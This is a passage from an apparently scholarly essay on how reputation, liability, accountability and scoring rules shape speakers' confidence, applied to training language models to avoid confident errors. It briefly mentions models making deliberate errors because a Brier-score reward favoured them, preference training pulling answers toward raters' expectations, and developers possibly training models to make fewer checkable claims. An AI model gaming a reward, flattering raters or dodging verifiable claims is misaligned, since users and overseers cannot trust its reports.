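Experts may also become more cautious as they succeed. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) considers experts such as surgeons, whose results depend partly on how hard their patients work at recovery. Patients work harder for a surgeon they trust. Suppose an operation suits the patient 80% of the time when a competent surgeon recommends it and 50% when an incompetent one does, and a suitable operation succeeds only if the patient makes the necessary effort. If half of the patients in suitable cases do so, competent surgeons fail 60% of the time and incompetent ones 75%, so a failure multiplies the odds that the surgeon is incompetent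 by 1.25. If 90% do, the failure rates are 28% and 55%, and a failure nearly doubles those odds. A success is equally informative in both situations. A trusted surgeon therefore has more to lose from a failure and recommends surgery only in clearer cases. She is even more cautious if she gives more weight to the future.

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that experts with a high reputation are less likely to copy others, because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. This is compatible with the prediction that reputation makes experts avoid risk, since a surgeon can avoid risky operations without following her colleagues. Whether reputation makes experts more cautious therefore depends on whether the choice is about taking a risk or departing from what colleagues do.

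### Liability and the speaker with nothing to lose

A speaker who loses her reputation loses future business, whereas a court can take money she already has. Suppose a house buyer loses 100,000 when a survey misses a serious fault. A quick survey misses such a fault in 5% of houses. A thorough survey misses one in only 1% of houses but costs the surveyor an extra 1,000 in time. Thoroughness saves buyers an average of 4,000 per house, more than the extra time costs. If the surveyor must compensate buyers for every missed fault, she saves that 4,000 herself, so she will be thorough.

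This fails if she cannot pay. If she owns only 20,000, thoroughness saves her 4% of that, or 800, which is less than it costs. She needs at least 25,000 for thoroughness to be worthwhile. (If she has to pay only when she has been careless, the figure is 20,000, because being thorough then removes the whole 5% risk.) With no assets, she will do the quick survey under either rule. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem. Rare lawsuits have a similar effect, as a wealthy surveyor who pays for only one missed fault in five faces the same expected bill as one who owns 20,000. Courts could in principle correct for that by awarding five times the damage, but a larger award gives a surveyor with no assets no more reason to be careful, so her employer or an insurer would have to pay.

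Liability can also make speakers too careful. Someone who gives bad advice may have to pay for the harm, but nobody usually sues over good advice that a speaker kept to herself. In the previous section, a right answer was worth 1 and a wrong one cost L. A speaker who receives only a share b of the benefit of a right answer, but bears the whole cost of a wrong one, will answer only if

p > L / (b + L)

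With L = 1, she should answer whenever she has a better than even chance of being right. If she receives only a tenth of the benefit, she will answer only when her chance is above 91%. Between 50% and 91% she stays silent, although her listeners would gain on average from hearing her. Defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid procedures to protect themselves from lawsuits, is commonly suspected to be an example. The designer of a training reward has an advantage over a court because the designer can set the reward for a right answer as well as the penalty for a wrong one.

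### Whether a model can be punished

In these theories, people weigh a gain today against a later penalty, so deterrence requires that they have something to lose, a future in which to lose it, and enough foresight to consider both. A language model in training has no savings or fees to lose, but training makes poorly rewarded answers less probable whether or not the model expected the penalty. In this respect training is more dependable than the law, which can fail to deter people who have little to lose or who care little about the future.

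*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the law puts duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. LawAI proposes giving them duties without necessarily giving them rights. One advantage would be that an agent could then commit a legal wrong, so courts could hold the people behind it liable as they hold employers liable for the wrongs of employees. An agent without rights would still be judgment-proof, because it could not own anything to pay with.

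Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that asserting something takes more than producing a sentence. The speaker's output must have the function of describing the world, and the people it speaks to must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. They accept that a model may meet the requirement about describing if developers have trained it for correctness. It fails, they think, on sanctions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out what Butlin and Viebahn take a sanction to involve:

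1. listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility;
2. the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
3. losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can certainly keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may also meet the second condition, because human judgements of their answers shape them during preference training. This may be generous, since raters usually compare individual answers and do not follow a model's record. Preference training is therefore closer to having an exam marked than to losing a reputation. They say that chatbots fail the third condition. A system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either requirement.

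They support the third condition with an imaginary thermometer. Users press a button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature or that its users have punished it.

Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has only a partial grasp of the practice. She does not guard her credibility, and losing it would do her little harm, but she can learn from an adult who corrects her when she calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur. They call toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters". The thermometer does not qualify, because it cannot defend or explain a reading, or switch from stating facts to telling a story. The term is a reasonable one for chatbots, but it does not show that they meet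 the third condition, since Williams and Bayne do not claim that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot.

Others reach Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion without relying on sanctions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that people who pass on knowledge by giving their word respect their listeners by trying to get things right for them. This kind of respect calls for respect in return. Since we owe none to present-day models, they cannot have it for us, and so cannot assert. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also accepts that accountability cannot pass to machines. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is less willing to excuse chatbots from responsibility. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you are responsible to that friend in particular for the truth of what you said. Löhr argues that users cannot make sense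 of a conversation with a chatbot without treating it as committed in the same way. Either chatbots do not really speak, or we need a broader idea of responsibility, and he prefers the second option.

The thermometer example is quite encouraging for the narrower purpose of reducing confident errors, because pressing the button makes the thermometer more accurate. A penalty has to be bad for a person because nobody can recalibrate her directly, but a developer can do roughly that to a model. So Butlin and Viebahn give a good reason not to call a deduction in training a punishment. Whether the deduction works is a separate question that depends on three practical differences between a model and a human speaker.

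### A speaker that does not remember

Many chatbots start each conversation with no record of the previous ones. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies what this does to promises. If a chatbot promises to send a reminder the next day, nothing happens until the user types another message. Four small open models mishandled 45.9% of requests for later action when they had no tool for it and had not been told so, compared with 4.4% for a leading model. A chatbot without memory also has no record of telling the same user something false last week, so each conversation looks like the last one in which it will advise that user.

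Reputation does not strictly require the speaker to remember, though. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, the audience keeps the record. Developers can also give a model external memory. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) concludes that an agent can keep the state of its promises in its own ledger, and a developer could store factual claims and their outcomes in the same way. This would help only if the model used the record, which GPT 4.1 largely failed to do in the job experiment by Barkan and colleagues.

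A better reply is that the same parameters produce the answers in millions of conversations, so overselling might please one user and still lose the trust of many others. The developer can account for both effects by training the model on a measure that covers all its conversations. The model would then act like an adviser who expects a long career, even though it remembers nothing. Such a measure is hard to find because trust builds up over months, while a training reward usually arrives within minutes.

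### Deterrence and modification

Human sanctions deter people in advance. Speeding fines, for example, work mostly on drivers who never receive one. In the first row of the table, the threat of losing the client keeps the adviser from overselling, so the client never has to leave. In training, however, a model has to produce a confident error before a deduction can discourage it. If a kind of error never appears among the model's attempts, the developer has to hope that the model generalises from the errors that did appear. After training ends, the developer applies no further deductions.

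A model that does not anticipate its audience could still develop the distortions described above. The economist hides her evidence because she is rewarded for hiding it, and training also favours whatever is rewarded. If raters prefer answers that match their expectations, preference training could shift a model's answers towards those expectations. The deliberate errors that Damani and colleagues saw under the Brier score also arose because training rewarded them.

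A model can, however, anticipate a scoring rule if it is stated in the prompt. For example, the instructions may deduct 3 points for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". A model that can estimate its own chance of being right can then apply the 75% threshold without any change to its parameters, much as a student can after reading the rules of an exam. An open rubric uses this idea. It is a test question that includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. The approach requires the model to have a fair idea of its own accuracy and a tendency to act on the points, and the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* often failed to act on them.

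Developers can try to train that tendency by varying the stated penalty and scoring each answer accordingly. If the model learns the general pattern, it may respond correctly to a penalty that was not used in training. Anticipation and modification are therefore not really alternatives, because modifying the model produces the anticipation. A driver who learns that the speed cameras are empty will speed up, but the model responds to the stated penalty even if nobody deducts points.

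### Users who cannot impose the cost

People misled by a human adviser can usually sanction the adviser themselves, as when a client leaves or a house-buyer sues. Butlin and Viebahn accordingly require that the agents a speaker interacts with be able to sanction it. A user who notices a chatbot's confident error can correct it, press a thumbs-down button or stop using it, but none of these changes the model's parameters unless the developer decides to use the feedback. The chatbot may well apologise, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that it is then echoing the sort of thing people say, and that there are reasons to doubt it is the kind of agent that can take responsibility.

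The developer fits the economists' theories much better than the model does. It has a lasting name, customers to lose and money that a court can take, it plans years ahead, and it controls the training. A related view in philosophy is that a chatbot speaks on behalf of its owner. Williams and Bayne discuss the philosopher Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and remains responsible for what she says in the shop. They object that the father can tell her what to ask for, whereas in a typical chat no human directly helps produce the chatbot's sentences. Löhr describes a related worry about a lift that learns from traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor, which the manufacturer could not have predicted.

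These are objections to treating the developer as the speaker, but a developer can be deterred without being the speaker. DeepSeek could not have foreseen that its model would give 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, but it could have measured how often the model gets birthdays wrong. Its expected losses depend on that rate, so it has a reason to lower it, just as an employer has a reason to train an employee better without foreseeing each of her mistakes.

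Reputation is a weak sanction when users rarely notice errors. If they detect one confident error in ten, the developer's expected loss of business is a tenth of what it would be if they detected every one, and a confident tone may attract customers in the meantime. Lawsuits could add to the developer's losses, but a start-up with few assets is as judgment-proof as the poor surveyor. A developer that wants to protect its reputation can train the model to be right more often and to admit doubt, or, like Davies's doctor, it can limit what anyone could check by training the model to make fewer verifiable claims.

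## Experiments on people: what happens to the reputation of confident advisers

In the economists' models, a client who catches an adviser in a confident error trusts her less afterwards. Psychologists have tested whether people behave this way, and for some years their experiments disagreed. In 2004 Price and Stone reported evidence for the confidence heuristic. They showed participants two stock forecasters who always agreed on whether a share would rise or fall and were both right in 18 of 24 forecasts, but one stated about 15 points more confidence. Participants saw the results and still preferred the more confident forecaster. By contrast, in a 2007 study using imaginary eyewitnesses, Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie found that a mistake damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's.

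This is the basis of the rival calibration hypothesis, under which listeners reward confidence only when it matches accuracy. Both hypotheses predict that people will believe a confident stranger, because listeners who don't know a speaker's record may presume that her confidence is deserved. The predictions differ only once listeners can see the record.

### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested both ideas with a guessing game. In their first study, 184 people, most of them students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. They spread their probabilities over fourteen ten-pound bands and earned lottery tickets for $100 prizes based on their accuracy, measured by a scoring rule related to the Brier score. Each participant also had a fictitious adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body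 picture. The adviser named one band, with a confidence that averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one. The last five came with correct advice but no confidence figures or feedback.

Participants then rated the adviser's competence, reliability and similar qualities, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score on a five-point scale. In a second study, 120 people did a shorter version with five photographs and free feedback.

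| Adviser | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right, 30% confident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong, 95% confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Being wrong affected an adviser's score more than confidence did. In the first study, being wrong lowered the score by 1.31 points on average, while confident and doubtful advisers who were both wrong differed by 0.61 points. When the adviser was right, confidence added only 0.33 points in the first study. In the second it added 0.14, which could be chance.

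Overconfidence did backfire, but it is not clear that participants were rewarding calibration itself. A calibrated adviser who is 30% confident will get five in a row wrong about 17% of the time, and five in a row right about 0.2% of the time. The doubtful adviser who was always right was therefore very badly calibrated, but participants hardly penalized him for it. The confident adviser who was always wrong is also an extreme case, since a calibrated adviser who is 95% confident would get five in a row wrong about three times in ten million. The exaggeration in Price and Stone's experiment was much smaller, and Sah and colleagues suggest that participants may not have noticed it. If so, listeners, like the Brier score, penalize small exaggerations only lightly.

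Sah and colleagues also measured influence separately from credibility, by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. In the first study, participants moved 84% of the way when the adviser had been right and 54% when he had been wrong. Confidence made no clear difference (67% for confident advisers, 71% for doubtful ones). Participants found the adviser who was confident and wrong less credible than the one who was doubtful and wrong, but there is no clear sign that they followed his advice less.

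These results depended on free feedback. The second study also had a group of 131 people who never learned whether the advice was right. They rated the confident adviser slightly higher than the unsure one, 3.54 against 3.20, and moved 93% of the way towards his estimates, compared with 60% for the unsure adviser. The adviser's accuracy had no effect, since they could not see it.

A further 126 people could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, when the most they could win on a photograph was two. They bought it 22% of the time. Confident advisers again had more influence than doubtful ones (77% against 54%). Participants with a doubtful adviser bought feedback 1.58 times out of five on average, and those with a confident adviser 0.63 times. They should have checked the confident adviser more, because you learn much more from one check on a person who claims 95%. She should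 rarely miss if she is honest, whereas a person who claims 30% expects to miss most of the time. Among participants who never bought feedback, the confident adviser had about twice the influence of the doubtful one (83% against 42%). Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made no difference to influence, although buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

The repeated-game theory assumes a fixed chance that a client notices an error. In this experiment, a confident claim lowered that chance. Participants with a confident adviser checked about 13% of the time. At that rate, the adviser with ten later dates, who gained 2 by overselling, would lose only 0.38 on average.

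### Confident words and a confident manner

Overconfident people do not always lose status, even when everyone learns the result. In three studies, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) gave people clear information about how well others had performed. Those who had been overconfident had no less status afterwards than those who had seen themselves accurately. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), which Anderson and Moore co-wrote, proposed that these results differed from those for eyewitnesses because the eyewitnesses had put their confidence into words, while the overconfident people in the status studies had mostly shown it through voice and posture.

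In their first experiment, 444 online participants tried to recognise emotions from photographs of faces, then chose one of two men as a partner for a round with a $50 prize draw. Half of the participants read what the men had said about their practice scores. One man said he had done excellently, better than the vast majority, and the other said he was probably below average. The other half of the participants watched short videos in which the men talked about where they came from and never mentioned the test. One man spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, and the other hunched and spoke softly. After choosing, participants learned that both men had scored below average and chose again.

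The table gives the share who chose the confident person before and after the results, in this experiment and four others with the same structure.

| Experiment | Participants | Confidence about the task | Confident manner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men | 444 | 68% → 40% | 69% → 67% |
| Two men, guessing ages | 201 | 59% → 36% | 69% → 66% |
| Two women | 311 | 69% → 38% | 71% → 66% |
| Two men, met in person or read about | 256 | 60% → 37% | 66% → 65% |
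| Two men filmed with a tablet | 536 | 83% → 47% | 77% → 63% |

In the first four rows, "confidence about the task" means a written claim. Each time, the claim won the first choice and lost the second, while a confident manner kept nearly all its advantage. The team had registered most of its predictions in advance, and the pattern came back in every version, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The penalty was smaller than the earlier benefit, though. In the first experiment, participants at first rated the man who claimed to have done excellently 0.90 standard deviations above his cautious rival. After the results he was 0.29 below. (By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.)

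The ratings also suggest that the penalty for boasting is only part of the explanation. On a six-point scale, the man who claimed excellence fell from 4.39 to 2.80, about as low as the man who merely looked confident, who fell from 4.12 to 2.82. Of their cautious rivals, the man who said he had probably done badly stayed at 3.19, while the man who only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. In this experiment, putting confidence or doubt into words mainly protected the man who admitted doubt. The version with women gave much the same result. When participants met the men in person, or saw them with a tablet, the confident man also fell further if his confidence concerned the task.

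Tenney and colleagues think that people escape punishment for a confident manner because they can plausibly deny having been confident. Listeners can't tell whether a loud voice means 70% or 95% confidence, or which claim it refers to. The researchers tested this explanation on 462 people, using one man who had said he was confident and another who had only looked confident. After the results, both men said that they had expected to do badly and had never been confident. Participants found this much more believable from the man who had only looked confident, by 1.09 standard deviations.

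The tablet experiment, in the last row of the table, is the cleanest test because all participants saw the same footage. One man nodded as he tapped the screen, and the other hesitated. Some participants believed the men were taking the emotion test, and the rest believed they were rating products online. The nodding man lost his whole advantage when participants thought he was taking the test, though he did not clearly fall behind the other man, since the final 53% to 47% split could be due to chance. He kept part of his advantage when participants thought he was rating products. This difference suggests that people do not simply forgive a confident manner.

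In the last experiment, 302 students acted as managers and judged two advisers, each of whom had made one good business decision and one disastrous one. One adviser had sounded confident about both decisions, and the other about only one. Among students who heard them speak, 83% thought the more confident adviser was better at the job before learning how the decisions turned out, and 45% did afterwards. The figures were 71% and 42% when he had also stated his confidence in writing, and 73% and 56% when students watched without sound. The last group still noticed that he was more confident, rating his confidence at 4.91 out of 6 against 3.31 for his colleague, but without his words they had less to hold against him.

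This fits the first item on the checklist, that a claim must be definite enough to be wrong. It also fits the findings of Kennedy, Anderson and Moore quite well, since people in groups seldom say how confident they are, but that link is an inference because Tenney and colleagues did not repeat the group sessions. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a confident manner is probably fluent, detailed prose with no stated confidence, and a reward model fitted to human choices could well learn to favour it.

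### Whether good evidence excuses a mistake

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that listeners punish a confident error more than a hesitant one, even though both misinform them, because a confident speaker has offered a kind of guarantee. She accepts a penalty if her message turns out to be unreliable, which gives others a reason to believe her. In three of their four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person and tended to follow the confident one. When the advice proved bad, they came to trust the unconfident person more.

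So far, the results agree with the calibration hypothesis. The guarantee theory also predicts that how much trust an adviser loses depends on why people accepted the advice. In two of the experiments, some participants chose between advisers who differed in competence instead of confidence, and followed the more competent one. When the advice turned out to be bad, advisers chosen for competence lost less trust than those chosen for confidence. Listeners seem to mind both that the speaker was wrong and that she asked for their trust by sounding confident.

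If confidence is a guarantee, a speaker might still escape blame by showing that she had good reason to give it. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested this in two online experiments, with 108 and 109 people. Participants read depositions from two witnesses to a car accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, one with confidence and the other without. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and said whose account of the accident they believed. They did this three times, as they learned more.

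| What participants knew | Confident witness | Hesitant witness | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: depositions only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both had named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger was his identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Second experiment: depositions only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both had named the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
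| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

Learning about the twin restored about four fifths of the credibility that the confident witness had lost. An earlier experiment with 105 people (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008) had found a full recovery, so it is unclear whether some penalty for the error itself remains. In the second experiment, the confident witness was right, but his credibility fell by 1.36 points when security footage showed that the passenger had had his back turned the whole time. The witness's hesitant colleague had also been guessing, but lost almost no credibility.

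These participants were in one respect fairer than a scoring rule, which penalises a careful but unlucky speaker as much as a careless one and relies on luck evening out over many claims. They also punished a true claim. The second item on the checklist, that the outcome becomes known, is therefore too strict, because people will penalise unwarranted confidence if they can see how poor the evidence was. Peer reviewers do something similar when they object to a conclusion that may well be correct.

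Written scenarios, or vignettes, make this kind of judgement unusually easy. Participants learned about the twin from the experimenter, who had no reason to mislead them. A real witness would have to bring up the twin himself, and it might sound like an excuse. Participants also lost nothing by believing the wrong witness. The photograph and partner-choice experiments involved real money, but only small sums, and participants knew each other for only minutes. None of these studies can show whether a reputation recovers over months, or how people treat a colleague whose successes they also remember.

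### Speakers with something to sell

The advisers and witnesses described so far were invented or played by actors following a script. The experiments could therefore measure how listeners treat an overconfident speaker, but not whether that treatment makes her more careful. This is a more serious gap, because the fourth item on the checklist requires a penalty that changes later behaviour. To see how speakers respond to an audience, researchers have to let them choose how much confidence to express.

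In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore had participants act as advisers and try to sell their advice. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser had her own customer. They were overconfident in both, and it helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, and a third experiment found the same effect when some advisers were better than others. Competition can help customers by letting them switch advisers after a bad tip, but customers who have to choose before seeing any results may pick whoever sounds surest, which pressures the other advisers to sound even surer.

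Customers could protect themselves by assuming that everybody exaggerates, but this would penalise honest advisers. David de Meza of the London School of Economics argues, in the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, that people do discount what others believe about themselves, and so underestimate anyone who is not overconfident. If listeners take ten points off every claim, an honest 70% sounds like 60%, and a speaker has to say 80% to be believed at 70%. Discounting corrects the average claim, but it gives honest speakers a reason to exaggerate too.

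Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, found that people may exaggerate without knowing it, which makes the exaggeration harder to correct. In Munich, 288 people took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they would meet other participants face to face, and could earn 15 euros by convincing one of them that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the meetings, everybody privately stated the probability that they were in the top two, and reporting their real belief gave them the best chance of winning a 3-euro prize. The average should have been 50%. It was 62.0% among those who expected to try to persuade someone and 57.8% among the others, a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations that only just reached statistical significance. In a second experiment with 400 people, the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%.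 The difference was just under five points after allowing for test scores, and the statistical evidence for it was much stronger.

Private confidence also made contestants more persuasive. To separate confidence from ability, the researchers showed each participant a coloured ball that had a 75% chance of correctly indicating whether she was in the top two. Among people with the same true result, the colour was random, so it could affect listeners only through confidence. In the meetings, contestants said one sentence stating their chance of being in the top two. In the main version of the experiment, each extra point of private confidence raised the listener's estimate by about 0.3 points. Most of that effect remained when the researchers controlled for the number the contestant had stated, so some of it presumably came from face and voice. Tenney and colleagues found confidence expressed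 this way hard to punish. In a third of the sessions, listeners first took a three-minute course in spotting lies, and the effect disappeared. But hardly any contestants in those sessions had received misleading feedback, so this is weak evidence that training protects an audience.

In the 400-person experiment, contestants who knew about the meetings early did no better in them than those who found out later. The second group's confidence had apparently caught up by then. This suggests that people can talk themselves into confidence very quickly when they need it, which doesn't contradict the result with the coloured balls.

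The penalty for exaggerating in the private reports did not prevent the inflation, but it was tiny. If the computer drew every probability with equal chance, overstating one's chances by five points cost less than half a cent on average, while the meeting offered 15 euros. A larger penalty might have kept beliefs closer to the truth. But a penalty on the public claim is harder to make effective than the economists' models suggest. In those models, the adviser knows that her tip has a 60% chance of being right and decides whether to call it certain. A speaker who has already persuaded herself sees no such decision to make, and the threat of losing a client if she is wrong will seem remote to her.

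## Experiments on people: accountability, stakes and scored forecasts

A speaker who has talked herself into certainty may not worry about being wrong, but she may still worry about having to explain herself. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, define accountability as the expectation that other people may ask one to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions. It is a mild sanction, since participants in most of the experiments faced at worst an awkward conversation.

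Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people how real test-takers had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the answers to another 16. One group knew that its predictions would be anonymous. A second group learned before seeing any answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them. The group warned early made more accurate predictions than the other two, and its confidence was more appropriate. Accountability seems to have changed how people read the evidence, because a late warning should have worked as well as an early one if the only effect were to make people cautious about what they said. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, add that more complex thinking about the test-takers accounted for both the greater accuracy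 and the more appropriate confidence.

### Why the audience's views matter

In Beck's interview with him, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people learn of it before they make up their minds and do not know what the audience thinks. They also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said. Beck adds, from Lerner and Tetlock's review, that people should also believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

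In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the conditions about timing and the audience's views. They asked 325 people about capital punishment, a freeze on nuclear weapons, affirmative action and university tuition. Some participants were anonymous. The rest expected to explain their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating an opinion. The researchers rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that some crimes warranted it, but worried about executing the innocent, scored 3.

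| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion stated first | Opinion, thoughts written first (7 = most liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who knew the audience's views shifted their own opinions towards those views, and their thinking was only slightly more complex than that of people with no audience. Agreeing is the easiest way to avoid criticism. If you don't know what the listener thinks, you have to prepare for a range of objections, and you may find a good one. The economist who predicts a recession because the public expects one is under the same pressure to agree. Tetlock told Beck that some people quickly return to their old opinion once the audience has gone.

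The third column is more worrying because it shows that, among people who had already stated an opinion, those who expected to defend it thought about it in simpler terms than those who did not. They spent their effort on reasons why they were right. Stating an opinion anonymously did not have this effect. Most of the sanctions described so far arrive after the speaker has made her claim, so instead of reconsidering it she may defend it, for example by saying that a forecast was wrong only about the timing.

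These differences are small, at most about half a point on a seven-point scale. Opinions about capital punishment have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that anyone became better calibrated. The evidence for better calibration comes from Tetlock and Kim.

Most people at work know what their audience thinks. *Do the Right Thing* looks at advertising agencies, where the supervisors of research staff tend to like numbers and the supervisors of creative staff tend to prefer empathy and personal judgement. Asking both groups of staff to justify themselves can push each towards its supervisors' way of deciding and make agreement harder.

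Even an unknown audience can make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger told students that a student named Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Some also learned that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. These details were useless, but they moved predictions towards the average, and did so more among students who expected to justify their answers. Those students also responded more strongly to extra information that was relevant, so they were not just being timid. Using more of the information, relevant or not, would bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy on tasks where they are overconfident, but could leave them underconfident when a single fact settles the matter.

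### Answering for the method or for the result

Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a judgement, whereas under outcome accountability they answer for whether it proved right. A scoring rule is a form of outcome accountability, and peer review is closer to process accountability.

Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured process accountability, in which people answer for their method rather than their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that it produced better-calibrated probabilities. They suggested that telling people to get the right answer doesn't tell them how, and may also put them under too much stress. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out a weakness in the comparison. In most of these experiments, people who answered for their method expected an interview about it. Some studies also interviewed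 people who answered for results about why they had succeeded or failed, but in others, including Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's, those people were offered only a cash bonus. Being asked for their reasons may make people feel valued, and that alone could have improved their judgments.

Other results are less favourable. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability had the advantage on simple tasks but not on complex ones. A later experiment, reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no effect on either measure.

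Intelligence agencies have to decide whether to judge their analysts by results or by method. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe problems with both. Judging analysts by results punishes them for bad luck and invites cheating. When Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose, they manipulated the timing of shipments to customers. Analysts could similarly raise their accuracy by making more easy predictions. But judging them by method can turn into a ritual in which they spend their time convincing superiors of their rigour and nobody checks whether they are right.

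Researchers compared the two systems over ten months in a forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, had paid university teams to forecast world events. In the fourth year, one team, the Good Judgment Project, enrolled 1,850 volunteers in an experiment. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and revise their probabilities until each question closed. They all took the same 90-minute course in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their results, their method or both equally.

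Forecasters accountable for results received Brier scores, while those accountable for their method received a monthly score out of 100. Half of that score depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied what the course taught. These raters could also revise their own forecasts after reading an explanation.

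| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led the reader to revise a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

This version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2, and saying 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The group held accountable for results was the most accurate. The gap between individual forecasters was much smaller, about 0.02, and appeared only on questions from later in the season. This suggests that people judged by results gradually learned from them.

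Forecasters who answered for their method wrote the most persuasive explanations: readers were most likely to revise their own forecasts after reading them. About 85% of revisions made the reader more accurate, whichever group the writer belonged to, so the more persuasive explanations helped readers more in total, though each revision helped no more than one prompted by another group. Forecasters who answered for both their method and their results came close to the best group in accuracy and in persuasion.

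In every group, people who reported using the course's guidelines more were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. Its members did not know the exact scoring formula, so they could not simply have inflated their scores. Perhaps writing a good explanation took effort away from finding a good number. Patil and colleagues had suggested another explanation, based on whether people know what their judges consider a good method. Participants in most laboratory experiments did not know, so they had to think widely, whereas organisations usually publish guidelines that people can conform to. The tournament's guidelines left a lot to forecasters' judgement, but forecasters could still learn from them what the judges wanted.

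The experiment does not show which system better curbs overconfidence. A Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the group judged by results may have improved in either.

### Three years of scored forecasts

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined calibration in the tournament's first three years, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. IARPA chose questions whose outcomes seemed neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Forecasters had to give a probability to every possible answer. Once the outcome was known, the researchers scored each day's forecast with the Brier rule, and they published rankings under names the forecasters had chosen. Anyone who skipped a question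 received the median score of the others, so forecasters had reason to answer only if they expected to beat the median. This works like an abstention payoff, except that its value depends on how well everyone else does.

Moore and colleagues found that forecasters were, on average, 65.4% confident in the answer they thought most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time. The researchers had randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, and to receive an hour of training in probability or none. The training warned about overconfidence and included a quiz on which people stated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been.

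| Condition | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
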